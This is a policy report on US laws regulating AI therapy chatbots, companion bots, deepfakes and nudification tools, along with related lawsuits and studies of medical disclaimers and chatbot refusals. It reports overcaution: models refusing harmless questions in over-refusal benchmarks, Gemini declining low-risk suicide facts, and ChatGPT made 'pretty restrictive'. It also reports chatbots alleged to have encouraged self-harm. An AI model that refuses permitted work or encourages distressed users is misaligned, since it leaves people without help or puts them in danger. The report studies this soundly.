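Companies reacted differently to the same law. Ash told people in Illinois that the state was still working out its policies and that "we've decided not to operate in Illinois" (Axios, *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist*, 2025). That sounds like uncertainty, but by October Ash's message to Illinois users said that legislators had banned apps like Ash but not general chatbots (Shastri, *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda*, 2025).

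The later message is more accurate. Ash was marketed as the "first AI designed for therapy", so a ban on offering AI therapy fairly clearly covered it. If so, its withdrawal from Illinois complied with the law and wasn't a chilling effect, although users there lost the product either way.

Earkick, which makes a chatbot, stayed in Illinois. Its chief executive, Karin Andrea Stephan, told Shastri that much about the law was still "very muddy". The company had at first avoided calling the chatbot a therapist, then adopted therapy terms because users were using them and they helped people find the app in searches. In September 2025 it dropped those terms, changing "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care" on its website. Users apparently kept the same chatbot under a more modest description, which a regulator worried about false claims might count as a success.

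Other companies told Shastri that they would change nothing until the law became clearer. Craswell and Calfee's model allows for both this reaction and excess caution.

The act's clearest restriction is on therapists. A licensed professional may not let AI interact with clients in any form of therapeutic communication, or use it to detect emotions. Therapeutic communication includes "offering emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress. This definition is narrower than it looks, because it applies only in a clinical or professional setting and restricts only what licensed professionals may hand over to AI. Oddly, a psychologist in Illinois can't offer patients a chatbot that the psychologist supervises, even though a company with no psychologists can probably offer a general chatbot that comforts users.

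The ban would cover Therabot, the most carefully tested product of this kind. In March 2025 a Dartmouth College team published the first known randomised trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental-health treatment, in people with anxiety, depression or eating disorders. After eight weeks, Therabot users had meaningfully fewer symptoms than people who didn't use it, and they rated it about as highly as a human therapist. A person monitored every conversation and stepped in if a reply was harmful.

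Nicholas Jacobson, whose laboratory leads the work, told Shastri that larger studies are needed and that Illinois offers developers no clear way to show that an app is safe and effective. The trial compared Therabot with no chatbot, so it can't show that a specialised tool does better than ChatGPT. Jacobson's team needs an exception for supervised use, so redrafting the definition of therapy would not help it.

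### What other states require

*State laws on AI therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026) counts 18 such laws in 16 states as of late October 2026. Moen writes for a mental-health app with an interest in the subject, but read each law on an official site. Six states regulate AI therapy directly. Rhode Island copied the Illinois law almost word for word in June 2026, and Vermont passed its own version that month. The other four laws differ considerably.

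| State | In force | Main requirement | Penalty per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | May 2025 | Chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and companies may not sell what users type | Up to $2,500 |
| Nevada | July 2025 | No company may present its AI as a therapist or doctor, or offer AI "specifically programmed" for professional mental-health care | Up to $15,000 |
| Illinois | August 2025 | Only a licensed professional may conduct therapy | Up to $10,000 |
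| Tennessee | July 2026 | No one may advertise AI as a qualified mental-health professional | $5,000 |

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) leaves out Utah, which permits them, and adds Colorado and Maine. California's governor vetoed the state's AI-therapy bill.

A company can easily follow Tennessee's law by watching its advertisements. Utah gives companies a defense if they file a safety policy with the state, which works much like a safe harbor. Nevada's phrase "specifically programmed" is more troublesome. If the developer of a general chatbot hired clinicians and trained the model to respond better to people in distress, a cautious lawyer might worry that this training made the chatbot "specifically programmed" for mental-health care. If the developer stopped the work on the lawyer's advice, the law would have deterred an improvement that its supporters would want.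 No developer appears to have reported stopping such work for this reason.

A larger group of laws covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. Moen counted twelve such laws in eleven states, led by New York and California. They require companies to tell users they are talking to AI and to have a procedure for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Those duties are reasonably clear, but 37 states considered nearly 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), and companies including Google have lobbied over their wording.

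Most of the terms that critics call vague appear in bills, not enacted laws. FIRE's *Same old playbook, new target* objects to New York's S 5668, which would fine a chatbot provider when a "misleading" or "harmful" reply leads to demonstrable harm. A true statement about a poor prognosis could count as harmful under the bill. FIRE also complained that California's SB 243 targeted undefined "rewarding" features, but legislators dropped a ban on unpredictable rewards before passing the bill.

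S 5668 would also shut down some companion chatbots for 24 hours whenever they detected signs of possible self-harm. This rule is fairly clear, but it could be triggered mostly by people who aren't in danger. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations that explicitly indicate suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a chatbot with 100,000 weekly users would have about 150 such users. If its detector caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 2% of everyone else, it would flag 135 people in danger and about 2,000 who aren't.

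If the chatbot responds by showing a crisis line's number, the 2,000 false alarms do little harm. If it shuts down, 2,000 people needlessly lose access for a day, and the other 135 lose it when they are in distress. The bill would treat those 135 people alike, although some might be safer cut off from a chatbot that encourages them, and others might lose the only conversation they were willing to have.

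### The lawsuits

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, alleging that its Character.AI app, which lets users talk to invented characters, caused her 14-year-old son's death by suicide. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, according to Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*.

Conway held that the app was a product insofar as the claims concerned defects in it, such as the alleged lack of age checks, rather than the ideas it expressed. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

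The line between defects and ideas could limit any chilling effect. A company that fears liability for missing age checks can add them without changing what its chatbot says to adults, whereas liability for ideas would give it a reason to avoid whole subjects. But the parties settled, and the case ended in October 2026 without a decision on either point. Suits against the company by three other families ended the same month. One was brought by Cynthia Montoya, whose 13-year-old daughter died by suicide within a year of starting to use chatbots (McQue, 2026, *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*). By 25 October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

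Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that it had misrepresented ChatGPT's safety and failed to warn people of its dangers (Walker and Lotz 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). In September he asked for a temporary order that would stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Such an order would block teenagers from getting harmless health answers as well as from having dangerous conversations. OpenAI said it wanted policies that apply to the whole industry. At least six more states sued the company on 14 October, and no court had ruled on any of these suits when Moen compiled the record.

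FIRE's *The case for treating adults as adults* warns that if adults who suffered distress win their lawsuits, developers will have to remove anything that could upset their most vulnerable users. FIRE points out that courts have refused to hold musicians and broadcasters liable when listeners acted on what they heard. The comparison has a weakness, because a songwriter can't know which listeners are in danger, while a chatbot's developer can build a system that recognises many at-risk users from what they type and changes its replies only to them. The warning is stronger where detection is poor, since a company that can't tell who is at risk has to be careful with everyone.

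### What companies changed

OpenAI announced in early August 2025 that ChatGPT would suggest breaks during long sessions and help people weigh their options on personal questions instead of giving a yes or no. Newspapers had been reporting that some users developed delusions during long conversations. Later in August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September.

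In October OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians judged the answers against OpenAI's own guidelines. The result suggests the model became safer for people in serious danger, but it doesn't show whether people with ordinary worries got less help.

In mid-October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" to be careful about mental health, which had made it less useful to many people without such problems. This is unusually direct evidence of excess caution. However, Altman gave mental health, not lawsuits, as the reason, and said OpenAI would relax most of the restrictions. The Raine lawsuit against the company was still pending, so fear of liability wasn't strong enough to keep them in place.

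Character.AI made a much larger cut. Citing news reports and questions from regulators, it announced in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters by late November. Before the announcement, several families had sued, and the Federal Trade Commission had opened inquiries into seven chatbot companies in September. Lawsuits, official pressure, bad publicity and alarm about the deaths all gave the company reason to act, so the timing doesn't show which mattered most.

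Some teenagers presumably lost comfort or harmless fun. But Character.AI also hosted characters like "Psychologist", and removing that one from children's phones is hard to count as a loss. It described itself as an expert in empathy and offered advice to anxious users, with small print telling them to treat everything it said as fiction (Ibarra 2026, *As AI 'therapists' dish out advice*).

Adults may lose the service too. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It told the court that high costs, possible litigation liabilities and "regulatory engagement" had left it unable to support the business, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The company said in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind the platform down if no suitable buyer appeared. "Chill" doesn't describe this case well, because the company was dealing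 with actual claims and had agreed to settle with many families before it filed.

### Disclaimers disappeared while the law was unsettled

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) found that newer models had almost stopped telling users that they aren't doctors. This suggests that fear of lawsuits doesn't govern how chatbots answer medical questions, because companies driven by that fear would at least keep the disclaimer, which is their easiest protection.

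Researchers collected 500 medical questions that people commonly search for online, with 100 each on symptoms, emergencies, medication, mental health and test results. Between February and April 2025, they asked 17 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek each question three times. They counted a disclaimer only if the model explicitly said it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with a disclaimer was 26.3% for the model from 2022, 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for models from 2024 and 0.97% for models from 2025.

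The team ran all the tests in 2025, so the 2022 figure describes an old model's answers in 2025, not the answers people received in 2022. The figure also comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which included a disclaimer in 81% of its mental-health answers but only 0.3% of its answers about medication, even though a wrong answer about a drug interaction can kill someone. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both from 2025, included no disclaimers.

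The use of disclaimers also varied widely between companies. Among models from 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%. Both companies faced the same American law, so they must have differed in their own judgement of the risk or in how they trained their models.

Sharma and colleagues also tested models on 1,500 medical images and reported that disclaimers fell from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models. The second figure doesn't fit their detailed results. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. Averaging it with the other three 2025 models, which had almost none, gives about 10%. Disclaimers on images still declined, but by less than reported.

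The study is good evidence that uncertain liability did not force developers to hedge medical answers up to early 2025. The tests ended before Conway's ruling and most of the lawsuits, so the study can't show what happened later. It also didn't count refusals. Because the tests used the companies' programming interfaces, they would have missed any warnings that ChatGPT's website displayed around an answer.

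### Answers that send people to a doctor

Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, but Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) did count it in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*. In July 2025, they put 227 real questions from patients with undiagnosed symptoms to four models, and 97% of the 908 answers indicated that the patient should consult a medical professional. Grok 3, which never included a disclaimer in Sharma and colleagues' study, explicitly or urgently referred patients to a professional in 89% of its answers.

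The two findings are compatible. Developers seem to have replaced "I am not a doctor" with "you should see a doctor", which is more useful to someone who is ill. Models also gave more urgent advice when the symptoms were more serious. But a doctor and a psychologist had judged 77 of the 227 questions minor enough for online advice to suffice at first, and most models usually told those patients to see a professional too. This looks like mild over-caution. It could lead patients to make an unnecessary appointment, but the models still answered the question, averaging 215 to 785 words depending on the model.

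Studies that use other definitions and questions find very different disclaimer rates. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of advice on low back pain, found disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to text questions and 28% of answers about images. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* found them in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays, whereas Sharma and colleagues found them in almost none of the answers that later versions of the model gave about chest X-rays. Any comparison over time therefore has to keep the questions and the definition the same.

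Fewer studies have measured how chatbots answer questions about self-harm. In 2025 Ryan McBain and colleagues at the research institute RAND wrote 30 questions about suicide, had clinicians rate their risk, and put each one to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions rated most dangerous. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the safest ones, such as requests for statistics. Gemini answered much less often, even when a question carried little risk. Google was probably withholding harmless facts, but the results don't show why. No published study appears to have asked the same self-harm questions before and after the lawsuits, so it isn't known whether the lawsuits made chatbots less helpful.

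### Who is left with what

The case for the Illinois law begins with the deaths and the fact that nobody had to check the products first. Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the law for the National Association of Social Workers, told Axios that the state would quickly close a shop whose owner falsely claimed to be a clinical social worker. Bob Morgan, the state representative who sponsored the law, objected to chatbots with "no malpractice liability" (Washington Examiner's *Illinois becomes first state to ban AI therapy*). A human therapist who harms a patient can lose a licence, and the patient can sue under settled rules. The governor also said the law would protect the jobs of behavioural-health workers, which Rinehart regards as protectionism. That motive is a reason to check whether the law restricts more than safety requires, though it doesn't make the safety argument wrong.

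Many people can't get a human therapist. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told Shastri that the country has a shortage of therapists and care is expensive. Wright thinks chatbots grounded in science and monitored by humans could help people before they reach a crisis, but says no such product is on the market. Hillman considers it a "privileged position" to offer a bot to people with serious problems because there aren't enough therapists. He is right that a chatbot is a poor substitute, but those people may have no therapist.

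The Illinois law mainly removes products that call themselves therapy. People there can still ask ChatGPT for help, so users of those products may move to general chatbots. Whether that makes them worse off depends on whether Ash was safer than ChatGPT, and no published comparison seems to exist. Researchers could have studied this when Ash suddenly left Illinois, by asking people who met its block message what they used instead and comparing them with Ash users in neighbouring states.

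A law could restrict false claims without driving away the most careful developers. Tennessee's advertising rule covers chatbots that pose as psychologists. An exception for licensed clinics that monitor conversations, as the team that tested Therabot did, would give Jacobson the route he says is missing. The crisis procedures that New York and California require for companion chatbots could also apply to any general chatbot that many people use for comfort, whatever its developer calls it.

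## Laws against deepfakes and AI-made sexual images

Deepfakes are realistic images, recordings or videos faked with software. The disputed wording about them is already law, unlike most of the vague wording in chatbot bills.

One video led to much of the litigation. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, a political commentator, posted a mock campaign advertisement on YouTube in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice said that Joe Biden had "exposed his senility". Kohls labelled it a parody. Elon Musk then shared it on X without saying it was a parody, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, replied that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal" (Spoto, 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*). In September 2024 Newsom signed two laws on election deepfakes.

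### California's election laws

The first law, AB 2839, let anyone who received "materially deceptive" election content sue the person who posted or reposted it. The content had to look authentic to a reasonable person and be "reasonably likely" either to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects or to falsely undermine confidence in an election's outcome. The poster also had to know the content was false or be reckless about it, but this requirement doesn't protect satirists, who know that what they post is false.

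Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 on 2 October 2024, about two weeks after it took effect, and ruled it unconstitutional on 29 August 2025. In his *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), he found the law's wording on harm too subjective. A fake clip of a candidate calling for open borders might please the candidate's supporters and offend everyone else, so nobody could predict whether it would harm the campaign. At the hearing, the state's lawyer took no position on whether the law covered Kohls's video.

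The law allowed satire that carried a disclaimer, but the required lettering was so large that it would often have filled the screen. Mendez wrote that a compulsory label "would kill the joke". He suggested narrower laws that might survive a court challenge, such as a ban on false statements about when and where to vote, or a law that only harmed candidates could enforce.

His injunction stops state officials from enforcing AB 2839 against the three plaintiffs: Kohls, the satirical website The Babylon Bee and the lawyer Kelly Chang Rickert. Another satirist could cite the ruling, but it doesn't bind other judges, and the law let private recipients sue as well as officials. Less prominent satirists therefore still face some uncertainty, although a lawsuit against them would probably fail.

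The second law, AB 2655, required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content. Its challengers predicted that it would severely chill political speech, but Mendez did not have to decide whether it would. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2025) bars the state from enforcing the law against X and the video site Rumble because it conflicts with Section 230, the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

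### The same parody in Minnesota

Minnesota passed an election deepfake law in 2023 and amended it in 2024. According to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*, it is a crime to share a deepfake within 90 days of an election if the person knows it is a deepfake and intends to harm a candidate or influence the result. The legal dispute is over how realistic a video has to be for the law to apply.

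Kohls also challenged this law, along with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reposted Musk's copy of the video. They lost, and a federal appeals court upheld the ruling on 9 February 2026 (Colloton (2026), in *Kohls v. Ellison*). The judges held that Kohls had no standing, meaning no personal stake that a court could protect, because nobody would mistake a video labelled as parody for the real thing. The trial judge had found that Franson waited too long to ask for an injunction.

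The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026), which represents the challengers, asked the full court to reconsider. It argued that "parody" appears in the video's title, not in the video itself, and that the statute makes no exception for labels. This is a fair reading of the statute. California's lawyers had also conceded that a voter could have believed the same video was real.

The Minnesota ruling gives satirists a usable rule, which is to put the word "parody" in the title. That is a much lighter burden than California's disclaimer requirement. But a copied clip loses its title, so the people most likely to break the law by mistake are those who pass on a joke without its label, as Musk and Franson did. The law also requires that they intend to influence an election, but this hardly narrows it, since most people who share political videos hope to do that.

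X also sued over the Minnesota law. In December 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino dismissed its Section 230 claim because X had shown no sign that it would knowingly spread deepfakes to sway an election. She did not rule on its free-speech claim.

### Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools

In May 2026 Minnesota became the first state to ban tools that make fake nude pictures of real people. Its legislators voted 197 to 1 for the ban. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* defines nudifying as altering or generating an image to show an "intimate part" that an original image of an identifiable person did not show. The result must be realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe the body part belongs to the person pictured. Whoever controls a website or program must not "allow" a user to do this, and faces a penalty of up to $500,000 for each access, download or use. The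 person pictured can also sue.

xAI, whose image tool is called Grok Imagine, sued on 27 July. It accepts that the state has a legitimate interest in stopping fake nudes of people who haven't consented, but says that the law reaches much further.

"Intimate part" is the main disputed term. Minnesota's definition includes the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast of any human being, according to Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on*. xAI says this covers shirtless men and people in swimwear. One of its examples is an AI picture of the politicians J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers. Another, according to News From The States, is a picture President Trump posted of himself and cabinet members in bathing suits in the Lincoln Memorial Reflecting Pool.

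In the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the state's lawyers say the law fully exempts parody because no reasonable person takes a parody for fact. But they also say that a picture of a politician as a shirtless strongman is "perfectly acceptable" if it is made with a program like Photoshop rather than an automatic tool, which implies that the same picture from Grok might be illegal. They confirm that the ban covers a realistic image of a clothed person edited into a speedo. The brief leaves it unclear whether a company should block the image of the sumo wrestlers.

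The word "allow" is also unclear. It might cover only companies that know about or permit the nudifying, but the law doesn't say so. xAI fears liability whenever a user gets past its safeguards. Levy and Ortutay (2026), in *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI 'nudification' tech*, reported its complaint that the law has no safe harbor for companies that try in good faith to comply. The state replied that xAI plainly knows how to find illegal uses of its product.

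The law exempts tools that require "technical skill", which it defines as a substantial application of individual skill and judgment by a human creator. The state intends this exemption to cover tools like Photoshop. Someone who spends an hour refining instructions to an image generator could also claim to meet the definition, and no court has decided whether they would.

The law has no exception for consent or testing. The state says consenting adults lose nothing, because they can take a nude photograph instead. That works for couples but not for a breast-cancer patient who wants to see how she might look after reconstructive surgery. A clinic that offered her an easy-to-use preview could break the law.

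The penalty is so large that even slight doubts give a company a financial reason to block an image. If xAI earns 1 cent from an image and risks a $500,000 penalty, it loses money on average by allowing the image once the chance of a penalty passes 1 in 50 million.

Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI's request to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban on 31 July, the day before it took effect, and again on 4 September. He found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm, partly because it had waited almost three months to sue, and he did not rule on whether the ban is constitutional. He wrote that a company that "genuinely feared irreparable harm" would have acted sooner (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). On 2 October a federal appeals court paused the ban while xAI appeals, without giving reasons (Bot Mutiny,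 *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*, 2026).

### What Grok stopped doing in Minnesota

Minnesota's nudification ban is the only one of these laws known to have led a company to disable product features in a single state. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI said it had disabled nudification for users in Minnesota and limited Grok Imagine there. xAI also said its moderation of image-editing prompts from the state had risen by more than 10%. The company blamed the threat of fines, and a restriction limited to one state is hard to explain any other way.

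It is much less clear that users lost anything lawful and useful. Much of what xAI disabled was nudifying real people, which its rules already banned everywhere. How much lawful speech was lost depends on how many of the extra blocked prompts asked for things like swimwear or shirtless politicians, and xAI hasn't published a breakdown. The size of the increase is also ambiguous. If Grok had been blocking 5% of such prompts, a 10% rise would take the figure to 5.5%, but a rise of ten percentage points would take it to 15%.

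All these figures come from a company that was asking a court to block the law. It had reason to emphasise the disruption, but also to show that it was complying.

The case could become an unusually good natural experiment, because the ban applied in Minnesota but not in Wisconsin, and only from 1 August until 2 October. xAI's logs would show whether it blocked more lawful requests in Minnesota than in Wisconsin during those two months, and whether the gap closed once the court had issued its order. If xAI kept blocking those requests after the order, that would support Kendrick's doubt that speech returns once a legal threat has gone. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* reports that Texas and California have also passed laws aimed at the operators of nudification services, which may allow further comparisons.

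### The federal 48-hour removal duty

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms that host users' posts to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

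The definition of an intimate image is narrower than Minnesota's. It covers exposed genitals and female nipples as well as sexual acts, so it would not cover the sumo wrestlers. A fake must also be "indistinguishable" from an authentic picture to a reasonable person.

Critics object more to the removal procedure. Anyone requesting removal must state a good-faith belief that the image is not consensual, but the Act sets no specific penalty for false requests and gives the poster no right to reply before the image comes down. The criminal offence excludes adult images that are a matter of public concern, but the removal duty does not. The people most likely to lose lawful posts are therefore adult performers whose former partners or rivals file false requests, and journalists who publish newsworthy pictures that include nudity.

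A platform that ignores a valid request risks a penalty of more than $50,000, while one that removes a lawful post in good faith is immune from suit. Together with the 48-hour deadline, this gives platforms a strong incentive to remove doubtful images. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law himself, and his critics often cite that remark as a warning of political misuse. The warning is a prediction, and the law's scope limits such misuse because it doesn't cover ordinary insults or mockery.

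The Act doesn't require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or how many posts they remove. Even those totals would not reveal over-removal, because most of the removed images may be ones Congress meant to cover. Researchers would need to check which requests in a sample were valid. Jennifer Urban and colleagues did this for copyright in 2016 and found that nearly 30% of the removal requests they sampled were of questionable validity. Most of those were bulk requests from automated systems, so the rate for people reporting pictures of themselves is probably much lower.

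The 48-hour deadline exists because platforms often ignored victims when no penalty was attached. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Li Qiwei and colleagues posted 50 AI-made nude images on X and reported them. Within about a day, X removed all 25 images reported as copyright violations. After three weeks, it had removed none of the 25 reported as non-consensual nudity. X had a legal duty to act on the copyright reports, but only its own policy covered the others. Because platforms respond to legal risk, the experiment suggests that the Act will get many abusive images removed, along with some lawful ones.

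xAI has itself pointed to the Take It Down Act as a less restrictive alternative to Minnesota's ban. Minnesota replied that removal comes too late, because the injury happens when the image is made, and that more than half of victims don't know who made it.

### Predicted and observed losses

| Law | Predicted loss | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Satire without a large disclaimer | The 2025 ruling identifies no video that a plaintiff withdrew |
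| California AB 2655 | Political posts that platforms would remove | The judge blocked the law on other grounds |
| Minnesota election deepfake law | Parody and political criticism | Kohls's video stayed on YouTube with a parody label |
| Minnesota nudification ban | Satire, swimwear and consensual images | xAI restricted Grok in the state from August 2026 |
| Take It Down Act | Lawful posts caught by false or doubtful requests | Platforms don't have to publish the figures needed to tell |

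American courts can strike down a speech law on predicted chill alone. Mendez wrote of a "real risk" that malicious lawsuits "could chill protected speech", and cited the Supreme Court's decision in the Ohio billboard case. That risk was enough for a ruling, and it makes sense to stop a bad law before it does damage. But the plaintiffs' victory in California is therefore not evidence that the state lost any satire. The law was in force so briefly before the first injunction that there was little to observe.

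Minnesota's court victories also do not prove that its laws chilled nobody. Kohls lost on standing, and Frank ruled against xAI mainly because of delay. People who decided not to share a clip would not have been in court.

Kohls is also a poor guide to how others behave. He sued two states over one video, and MediaPost's *Political Commentator, Lawmaker Press Challenge To Minnesota's 'Deep Fake' Ban* reported that the clip was still online with a notice about altered content. A less combative satirist might have given up the idea, so the survival of one famous parody doesn't rule out that amateurs have abandoned theirs.

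### Who warns of a chill

Most warnings of a chilling effect come from people with something to gain if a court or legislature believes them. Kohls and The Babylon Bee make political satire, so a vague law threatens their own work. Free-speech groups such as FIRE have no product to protect, but they oppose speech restrictions on principle and look for cases that will set a precedent.

xAI's position is weaker. Its complaint speaks of its users' freedom of expression, while its terms forbid some of the very images at issue. It told the court that in 2026 it had suspended more than 50,000 accounts and made over 70,000 reports to the national centre for missing and exploited children, but it gave no comparable figure for lawful images that the ban would stop. Minnesota's lawyers say that SpaceX, which owns xAI, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from lawsuits,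 including those over Grok's images. A company in that position would want to defeat a law that adds $500,000 penalties even if no user ever lost a joke.

xAI's self-interest doesn't make its argument false, since the definition of "intimate part" is broad and the state's explanation is inconsistent. But a company can truthfully call a law vague while objecting mainly to the parts that are clear. If Minnesota redrafted the definition, xAI would still face ruinous penalties for ordinary fake nudes.

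Companies can also influence the wording before a law passes. The journalist McQue reported in 2026 that Google was drafting chatbot laws around the country. A large developer can offer legislators precise duties that it already meets, then criticise tougher proposals as vague. Clearer wording may be an improvement, but companies can use warnings about chilled speech to argue for either clarifying a duty or just reducing it. Legislators should check which of these a company's draft does.

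Politicians also have an interest in election deepfake laws, because these laws protect them from ridicule. AB 2839 penalised fakes that could hurt a candidate but not those that could help one, which Mendez treated as viewpoint discrimination.

### The silence of people in the pictures

Supporters of these laws reply that deepfakes drive their victims out of public life. In February 2026, three women testified to Minnesota legislators after one man had nudified pictures of them and dozens of others. Molly Kelly was six months pregnant when she found out, and stopped going to work because she didn't know where the images were. Jessica Guistolise was afraid to leave home for weeks. Megan Hurley missed two months of work and went into debt while helping to identify the other women.

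The bill's supporters chose these witnesses, who described withdrawing from work and social life more than from public debate. The Indian journalist Rana Ayyub is a clearer example of chilled speech. In 2018, opponents circulated a pornographic deepfake of her after she commented on a political controversy. She later wrote that she had become much more cautious about what she posted and often censored herself.

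Wider surveys support the argument, although they cover online abuse in general. In a 2017 poll of women in eight countries for Amnesty International, about a third of those who had experienced abuse on social media said they had stopped posting their opinions on certain issues. The figure doesn't show how many stopped because of sexual images, or for how long.

These women are silent because they fear other people, not the law, so their silence isn't a chilling effect in the legal sense. It is still a loss of lawful speech, and Schauer's reason for preferring too much speech to too little doesn't settle the matter when there are speakers on both sides. *When Law Frees Us to Speak* (2019), by Danielle Citron and Jonathon Penney, reports a survey that asked American internet users how they would react to laws against online harassment. The answers suggested that such laws would encourage women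 to speak online. People's predictions about their own behavior are weak evidence, but many claims of chilling rest on the same kind of evidence.

Whether a ban protects more speech than it suppresses depends on the case. Stopping a user from making Grok undress a classmate suppresses nothing worth protecting, and without the ban the classmate may stop posting altogether. Banning a picture of two governors as sumo wrestlers protects hardly anyone. Minnesota could keep most of its ban's benefit and remove much of the uncertainty by adopting the federal definition of an intimate image and exempting adults who consent.

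## Refusals of lawful requests: do they follow the law?

xAI has said that it blocked more image prompts in Minnesota, but only the company knows what those prompts asked for. Researchers who study text chatbots can avoid this problem by writing lawful prompts themselves and counting how many each model declines. If fear of the law causes refusals, the count should vary between countries with different laws, change when a law changes, and be highest on the subjects the law covers. So far, only Chinese models fit this prediction well.

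### How researchers count needless refusals

Most models answer nearly all ordinary questions, so tests for over-refusal use harmless questions that look dangerous. XSTest, an early set from 2023, included questions such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. Llama 2, a Meta model from the same year, flatly refused 38% of the safe questions. OR-Bench (2024) is much larger, with 80,000 prompts that a language model produced by rewriting harmful requests into harmless ones that resemble them.

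A model that answers everything never over-refuses, so researchers also ask harmful questions. The table shows invented results for 1,000 harmless questions and 200 harmful ones.

| | Model refused | Model answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless questions | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |
| Harmful questions | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The over-refusal rate is 80 ÷ 1,000, or 8%. The missed-harm rate, meaning the share of harmful questions that the model answers, is 20 ÷ 200, or 10%. A stricter version of the model might answer only 10 of the harmful questions but refuse 200 of the harmless ones. It would then give 10 fewer harmful answers and 120 fewer good ones. That may be justified if the 10 harmful answers were recipes for nerve gas, but not if they were rude jokes.

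Some researchers merge the two rates into one score. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) uses F1, which combines recall (the share of harmful questions refused) with precision (the share of refusals that were justified):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

In the invented example, recall is 180 ÷ 200, or 90%, precision is 180 ÷ 260, or 69%, and F1 is 0.78. With 2,000 harmful questions and the same error rates, F1 would have been 0.93. F1 therefore depends partly on the mix of harmful and harmless questions, and readers need both error rates to interpret it. That paper also took its 500 harmless queries from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, so it probably missed some refusals triggered only by risky-looking wording.

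Researchers also disagree about what counts as a refusal, so percentages from different studies are hard to compare. Some say a model has answered if it writes a Facebook post that makes the requested argument and then adds objections. Others say a model has refused if it writes a balanced essay when the user asked for a yes or a no.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 models, found over-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.7%. One of the models, Llama-3-8B, declined to create a website because it would feature "debatable content". That model dates from 2024, so the range covers more than the newest systems.

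The audit found almost no correlation between a model's over-refusal rate and how often it complied with harmful requests (r = −0.03). With only 21 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41, so there may still be a moderate trade-off. But the models with the highest over-refusal rates were not noticeably safer, which makes it hard to defend a high refusal rate as necessary to prevent harm.

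### Chatbots have answered more since 2024

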